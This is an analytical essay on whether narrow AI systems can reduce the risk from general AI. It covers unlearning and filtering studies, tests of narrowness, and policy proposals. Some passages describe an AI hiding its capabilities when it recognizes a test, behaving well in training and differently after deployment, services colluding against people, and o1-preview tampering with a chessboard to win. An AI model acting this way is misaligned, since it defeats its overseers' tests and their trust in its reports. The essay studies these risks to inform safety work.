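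A model can learn a good deal from the small amounts of text that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. The weak AI in MIRI's procedure would have to filter very thoroughly, since stray remarks about patients and researchers could teach its successor about people in the same way.

Another approach lets the model learn the subject only in a part of the network that developers can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a few of a network's internal units for biology. During training, articles labelled as biology changed only those units, which the researchers set to zero afterwards. This reduced computing efficiency by about 5%.

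Text with missing labels does less harm with this method than with filtering, where every token the filter misses has its full effect. Once the reserved units have begun to specialize, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those units too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million.

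Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added a separate module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and could switch each one on or off. When half of the training data had no labels, an 800-million-parameter model with its modules off did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the model did as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. The modular model was still far from ignorant of the removed subjects, although some of its performance reflects a general command of language.

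These methods require training a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues instead altered existing mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They added new experts and trained them on the hazardous subject, while training the old experts on general text so that their hazardous knowledge faded. Then they deleted the new experts and cleaned up what remained.

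Methods for building narrow systems are usually compared with unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to suppress its knowledge of a subject. The results below show how much ability the model kept with each method and how well the method's effect lasted through further training.

| Method | Subject removed | Ability left | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | Biological threats | Chance level on the harder of two tests | Resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens about the subject |
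| Filtering tokens (Rathi and Radford) | Medicine | About chance level on medical exam questions | Needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as after unlearning |
| Removable units (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology | Less than after filtering | Recovered after 92 million biology tokens, against 13 million after unlearning |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | Four specialist subjects | About the same as after filtering | About as resistant as filtering to retraining on 0.5 million tokens |
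| Removable experts (Jin and colleagues) | Biological threats | 32.4% on a test where the original scored 83.2% and chance is 25% | Rose to 42.8% after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, against 78.3% for the best unlearning method |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For example, Jin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately tried to restore the missing knowledge. Still, knowledge was consistently harder to bring back if the model had never acquired it, or if researchers had deleted the part of the model that held it, than if they had only suppressed it. None of these methods makes relearning impossible. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps of retraining could probably run thousands, and they expect good data on the subject to be the scarcer resource.

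Filtered models can also use facts they never learned in training if those facts appear in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to reason with them. A medical AI built this way could stop being narrow as soon as someone connected it to a search engine.

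All five experiments removed a limited subject from a language model that was still trained on text about people, companies and computers. The subjects on MIRI's list would be much harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can learn from almost anywhere. Nearly everything people write also contains some knowledge of human behaviour. MIRI's procedure selects what to keep, so the developers don't have to recognize every sentence that reveals something about people, but the AI can learn only what the special-purpose language can express.

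### Tests of narrowness

To show that a system had stayed narrow, developers would need to test it for skills outside its domain, knowledge of its operators and its own training, and planning beyond its task.

Testing for skill outside the intended domain is the most familiar of these. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model only on historical text with a cutoff of 1913, then built a test from 2,344 events. The test measures both whether the model is competent and whether it keeps to its cutoff, because a broken model would pass a test that checked only for ignorance.

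Test scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of knowledge about biological threats. Fine-tuning raised the score of Jin and colleagues' model from 32.4% to only 42.8%, so the increase may not mean that the model relearned any biology.

An AI that knows only a language of medical facts couldn't answer questions about game theory. As with a chess network, developers would instead have to measure how quickly a copy of it learns something new, such as simple bargaining games. They would need to compare the copy with both an untrained network and one trained on equally complicated artificial data, since almost any training might help a network learn somewhat faster.

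Developers could test whether a system knows about its operators by changing a fact about the operators and checking whether the system's internal state changes. For instance, they could give it the same patient records in two arrangements, the one staff normally use and the one they use just before stopping a training run. If the system responded differently, it would have detected a sign of its operators' behavior, though it would not necessarily understand who they are.

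A model's knowledge of its own training could begin with something equally simple. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as unfiltered models. They suggest the filtered models did this by separating material they had trained on from material they hadn't. In the experiment, this helped the model that had lost the most medical text learn to refuse medical questions. But a medical AI with the same ability could tell its training data from the new cases it meets after release. If it ever learned to plan, it could behave well on the training data and differently on the new cases.

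To test whether a system plans beyond its task, developers could offer it an option that helps only later. Suppose a medical AI designs studies in a simulated laboratory, and one option gives it more laboratory time in future without improving the present study. The developers run the simulation twice, once with more studies to follow and once with none. A system that plans only for the present study should make the same choice both times. One that takes the extra time only when more studies will follow is planning beyond its task. Researchers could also look for plans inside the network, as they did with the Sokoban player.

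### What a passed test leaves uncertain

Suppose a system doesn't fail in any of *n* independent trials. If its failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that the trials can't exclude with 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the system could still fail as often as once in 1,000 uses. This limit holds only if later uses resemble the trials, and the sharp left turn argument is about situations that differ from them.

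Deliberate attempts to bring out a hidden ability are more informative than random trials, but they show only what those particular attempts achieve. O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that other attacks would probably recover more.

Retesting after each fix weakens the evidence further. Suppose a test catches 90% of systems that have become too general, and developers apply a dozen fixes in turn, none of which works. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Developers who release the first version that passes would therefore probably release a system that is too general. This is the practical case for MIRI's rule of stopping at the first warning sign.

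A pass also applies only to the version tested. More training could let a medical AI infer things that a weaker version couldn't, so developers would have to repeat the tests after every increase in size or skill. The larger the increase, the more new abilities could appear between tests.

The hardest case is a system that recognizes a test and hides its capabilities. It would need to have some information about its operators or its training, so the search for that information matters more than the other tests. If the search misses it, the system could pass the other tests by hiding what it can do.

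## Whether narrow systems can do enough to work as a hedge

Hedging through narrowness means reducing the risk from misaligned general AI by building only systems confined to particular domains. The main difficulty is that even if one developer could prove that its medical AI knew nothing but medicine, other companies could go on building general systems. The other difficulty is that people may not be willing to give up what only general models can do.

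### Why a safe system may be too weak

People often ask Yudkowsky why developers don't use AI only for some job that seems safe. He answers in item 5 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that the job sometimes requires more powerful thinking than it appears to. More often, he says, the job really is safe, but a system that does only that job is like a sponge, which is also very safe and won't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later.

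On this view, the first developer to have a powerful AI must use it to stop all the others, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He doesn't advocate this, and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power would be needed. In item 7 he argues that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else. The other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. The AI would therefore have to do something its makers couldn't work out for themselves, and Yudkowsky doesn't think such a system could be weak enough to be safe.

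Item 11's point about failed attempts at nanotechnology also applies to destroying the world's GPUs, because people would notice the first attempts. The AI would therefore have to rely on skills it had learned from cheap, safe tasks, which a system confined to one domain could not do. Such transfer is the strongest form of premise 2, and the AI's alignment would have to carry over as far as its skills.

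Item 7 is the least secure of these steps, because it rests largely on people having looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. Yudkowsky, for instance, dismisses using GPT-4 to improve public debate as far too feeble. But persuasion may matter more than he allows. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), some AI industry leaders are urging Congress to impose limits, and employees of several leading companies have endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence. This hasn't stopped anyone so far, but it suggests not every developer is determined to resist restraint.

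### The objection with and without an agreement

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when nothing restrains the other developers. As an illustration, imagine six developers, each with a 5% chance per year of building a dangerous general system. If *p* is the yearly chance, *n* the number of developers and *T* the number of years, the chance that at least one of them builds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ

Over ten years, this gives:

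| Situation | Chance that someone builds a dangerous system |
|---|---|
| All six developers continue | 95% |
| One of the six builds only narrow systems | 92% |
| Four of the six build only narrow systems | 64% |
| An agreement cuts every developer's yearly chance to 0.2% | 11% |
| The same agreement, but the yearly chance doubles every two years | 53% |

One company's decision makes very little difference here, as we would expect from item 5. The decision could matter more if that company were far ahead, but Yudkowsky guesses in item 4 that five others would catch up within about two years.

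The last row of the table illustrates the rest of item 4, where Yudkowsky argues that even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the danger. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups would become able to build a dangerous system. He thinks the deadline disappears only if hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide.

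This condition is very demanding, but it leaves a place for narrow AI. The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky called for in TIME might include an exception for biology. Governments would enforce the ban, so a biology-only AI wouldn't have to stop anyone from building general AI. It would only need to be useful, which might also make the ban easier for people to accept. The objection in items 5, 7 and 11 therefore counts against narrow AI as a substitute for an agreement, but has little force against narrow AI built under one.

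No such agreement exists, and some governments are hostile to the idea. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described AI development as a race that the United States was winning against China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that AI could become superhuman in every field through a large collection of specialised services, without a single powerful agent.

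For example, a team looking for a new antibiotic might ask one service to propose molecules, another to predict their side effects and a third to find mistakes in the first two services' work. People would then choose which molecules to make. Each service would have a defined task and a limited budget, and would stop when it finished. If no service could do a job, other services would help people develop a new one that could. The collection could keep gaining abilities this way without any single service having to learn everything.

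Drexler's proposal mainly describes how AI could develop and includes no legal prohibitions. It allows superhuman performance at any task, including AI research, but leaves out a general agent that pursues lasting goals of its own across many domains, which Drexler thought people could do without. He also allowed services to have broad knowledge of the world, as good translation requires. Many of his services would therefore be broad systems with narrow tasks, and o1-preview's tampering with the chessboard shows how much can go wrong with such systems.

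The services might act as a general system once someone combines them. A planning service with access to all the others could do nearly anything a general reasoner could. Drexler accepted that the collection would be general, but argued that general ability doesn't require a single goal. An economy can produce almost anything, even though its firms don't all share one aim. He also thought developers could make it difficult for services to work together against people by training them differently, limiting what they remember, and having some look for faults in the others' work.

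This reply is good if the services really are different. Suppose five services review a plan, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious danger in it. All five will miss the danger once in 100,000 plans if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes. A company that saves money by filling every role with the same general model loses most of the protection Drexler had in mind.

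Drexler also answered the objection that narrow systems would be too weak, arguing that his services would be very powerful in combination. He expected that by the time someone built a dangerous general agent, other people would have superhuman services that could help them defend themselves. If they could withstand such agents, they wouldn't have to prevent every one from being built. But the defenders would have to stay ahead, and services that automate AI research would also make it easier for a careless developer to build such an agent.

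### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants people to build tools that lack at least one of these. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in its field but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilful but not general. A language model that only answers questions can be general and intelligent without being autonomous.

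Aguirre proposes stricter rules for systems that have more of the three properties. Developers would face few conditions if their system was strong in only one. If it was strong in all three, they would need government approval before training it and would be strictly liable for any harm. He would also ban any model that took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, or that performed more than 10²⁰ a second when running, until countries agreed to lift the limits. The training limit is 10,000 times the amount of computation above which the European Commission presumes a model is general-purpose.

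Aguirre proposes restraint for everyone, so the weak-system objection doesn't apply to the main form of his proposal. Item 4 does apply, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, a model trained at the limit ten years from now would match one that would take about 10³⁰ operations to train today. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit.

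Aguirre's proposal permits much more than narrow AI. People could keep general models as long as the models didn't act on their own. This makes the proposal more attractive but also weaker, because autonomy is much easier to add to a model than generality. A programmer can connect a question-answering model to a command line and let it run repeatedly without supervision, whereas giving AlphaFold a knowledge of law or psychology would mean training a different model. The narrow systems Aguirre would allow are therefore much further from the combination he fears than the general ones are.

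### What people would have to give up

Medicine is the usual example of what AI could do for people, and it is also where specialised systems have the best record. According to a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI and its politics, DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict structures for every protein in the human body and released them in July 2021, after researchers had spent about 50 years working out half of them by hand. The article says AlphaFold succeeded because DeepMind had a huge, clean collection of known structures to train on and knew exactly what the output should look like, and because biologists already had ways to check the answers.

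Cancer research has none of these advantages. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and there is no comparable collection of data about them. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell change. The most important measurements, such as whether a treatment keeps people in remission for five years, are also the slowest.

The Transformer article concludes that more intelligence would help with some of this work, but researchers would still have to wait for data. General models could improve researchers' code, help them decide which experiments to run and make data easier to process. Companies and investors spent more than $70 billion on bringing AI into the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, but when the article was published, no drug that its makers described as AI-discovered had reached the market.

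Medicine may therefore lose less by doing without general models than AI companies suggest. For example, a drug might take twelve years to develop, with four years of laboratory work and eight of trials. If specialised tools halved the laboratory work, the total would fall to ten years. If general models cut that work by 90%, it would fall to 8.4 years. In both cases, trials would take up most of the remaining time.

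However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to improve the quality of new drugs as well as their number. If general models raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same trials would produce three times as many treatments. Nobody knows whether they would, or how much of the improvement specialised tools could achieve alone. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Transformer quotes, has a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer, but she wrote that she would still wait longer for a cure if that allowed a more careful approach to AI.

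Outside medicine and the physical sciences, the policy would mean giving up more of AI's benefits. A general model produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and general models provide most of the help people now get from AI with programming, writing and office work. Those jobs draw on too many subjects for a system limited to one. A program that could draft a company's letters, for instance, would need some information about its products, its customers and the law.

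Commercial pressure also favours general models. If specialised systems for a hundred jobs would each cost $10 million to build and earn $8 million, nobody would build any of them. A general model that cost $300 million and did all hundred jobs less well, earning $5 million from each, would make a profit of $200 million. Its developer can spread the cost over unrelated customers without having to know in advance what they will want.

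Specialised companies can still do well where the data don't yet exist. Jory Bell, a biotech investor, told Transformer that he tends to favour companies that have found a unique way to produce a dataset in an area that lacks one. Those companies then have data that a general model can't learn from the internet. But the companies with the most computing power are pursuing self-improving general models, on the assumption that problems like cancer require superintelligence. A policy of keeping AI narrow would have to work against that investment, and if only a few firms held back voluntarily, the rest would take the profits.

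### Where the law draws the line

European law already distinguishes general from specialised models, though not to ban either. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude the chess model and the speech transcriber described earlier from the general-purpose category, even though both exceed the computing threshold. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists weather modelling as another excluded use, and notes that the guidelines don't define "significant generality", the quality that a general-purpose model must have. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model below the threshold may still be general enough to count. Officials therefore have to judge each case.

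European law places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, and none of these duties applies to narrow models, however skilful they are. A company must document its general-purpose model, explain the model's abilities and limitations to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

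The Commission deals sensibly with general models that companies sell for a single purpose. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Most firms will use far less and so avoid those duties, but the original model remains general-purpose and its developer keeps its own.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Congress hasn't passed it, and Fortune considers it unlikely to pass. Their summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of domains, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of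 humanity. Including easily modified systems would help with the weakness in Aguirre's proposal, because a developer couldn't escape the ban merely by leaving out an ability that was simple to add.

A superhuman protein predictor wouldn't meet the first test because it isn't broad, or the second because it can't make such plans. But the bill would also ban any system with even one "precursor" trait, and those traits aren't defined by breadth. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, says there are six. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

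The traits correspond quite well to the later premises of the sharp left turn argument. A system that deceives people or changes its own functions can more easily get around its restraints, and one that can hack or design weapons could cause irreversible harm. Listing AI research also catches a danger that a test of breadth would miss, because a narrow program that only designed better AI could help someone build a general reasoner.

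Traits can also be too broad. A program that can only play poker deceives people whenever it bluffs. Courts might decide that the bill doesn't cover bluffing, since it defines a precursor as something that could lead to superintelligence. The trait concerning AI research is a larger problem, because the sponsors said when they announced the bill that existing models can already automate research to build smarter AI. *Reason* concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw what the leading companies are building now. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. He has since said that a shorter bill aimed only at AI that builds better AI should be a priority.

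Five systems show how differently the three approaches would probably work in practice:

| System | Aguirre's proposal | EU guidelines | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weather model | Few conditions | Not general-purpose | Outside the ban |
| Self-driving car | Moderate conditions | Not general-purpose | Outside the ban |
| Protein-design program | Few conditions | Not general-purpose | Banned if it helps to design biological weapons |
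| General model that only answers questions | Moderate conditions, with a limit on computation | General-purpose | Banned if it has a listed trait or broadly matches people |
| General model that works autonomously | Strictest conditions, with the same limit | General-purpose | Banned on the same grounds |

A national ban also wouldn't bind developers in other countries. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. If four of the six developers in the earlier illustration were American, a law that stopped all four would still leave a 64% chance that someone else built the dangerous system within ten years. The bill's sponsors want the United States to seek agreements with other countries and use export controls to prevent this, but the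 domestic ban would take effect even if those measures weren't yet in place.

### Harms that narrowness leaves untouched

A narrow system can do exactly what its user wants and still be dangerous, because the user may want to hurt people. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used protein-design programs to rewrite known toxins and other dangerous proteins. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders often failed to recognize the new versions. Updating the screening software helped, although it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Better alignment wouldn't have helped, nor would confining the programs more strictly to biology.
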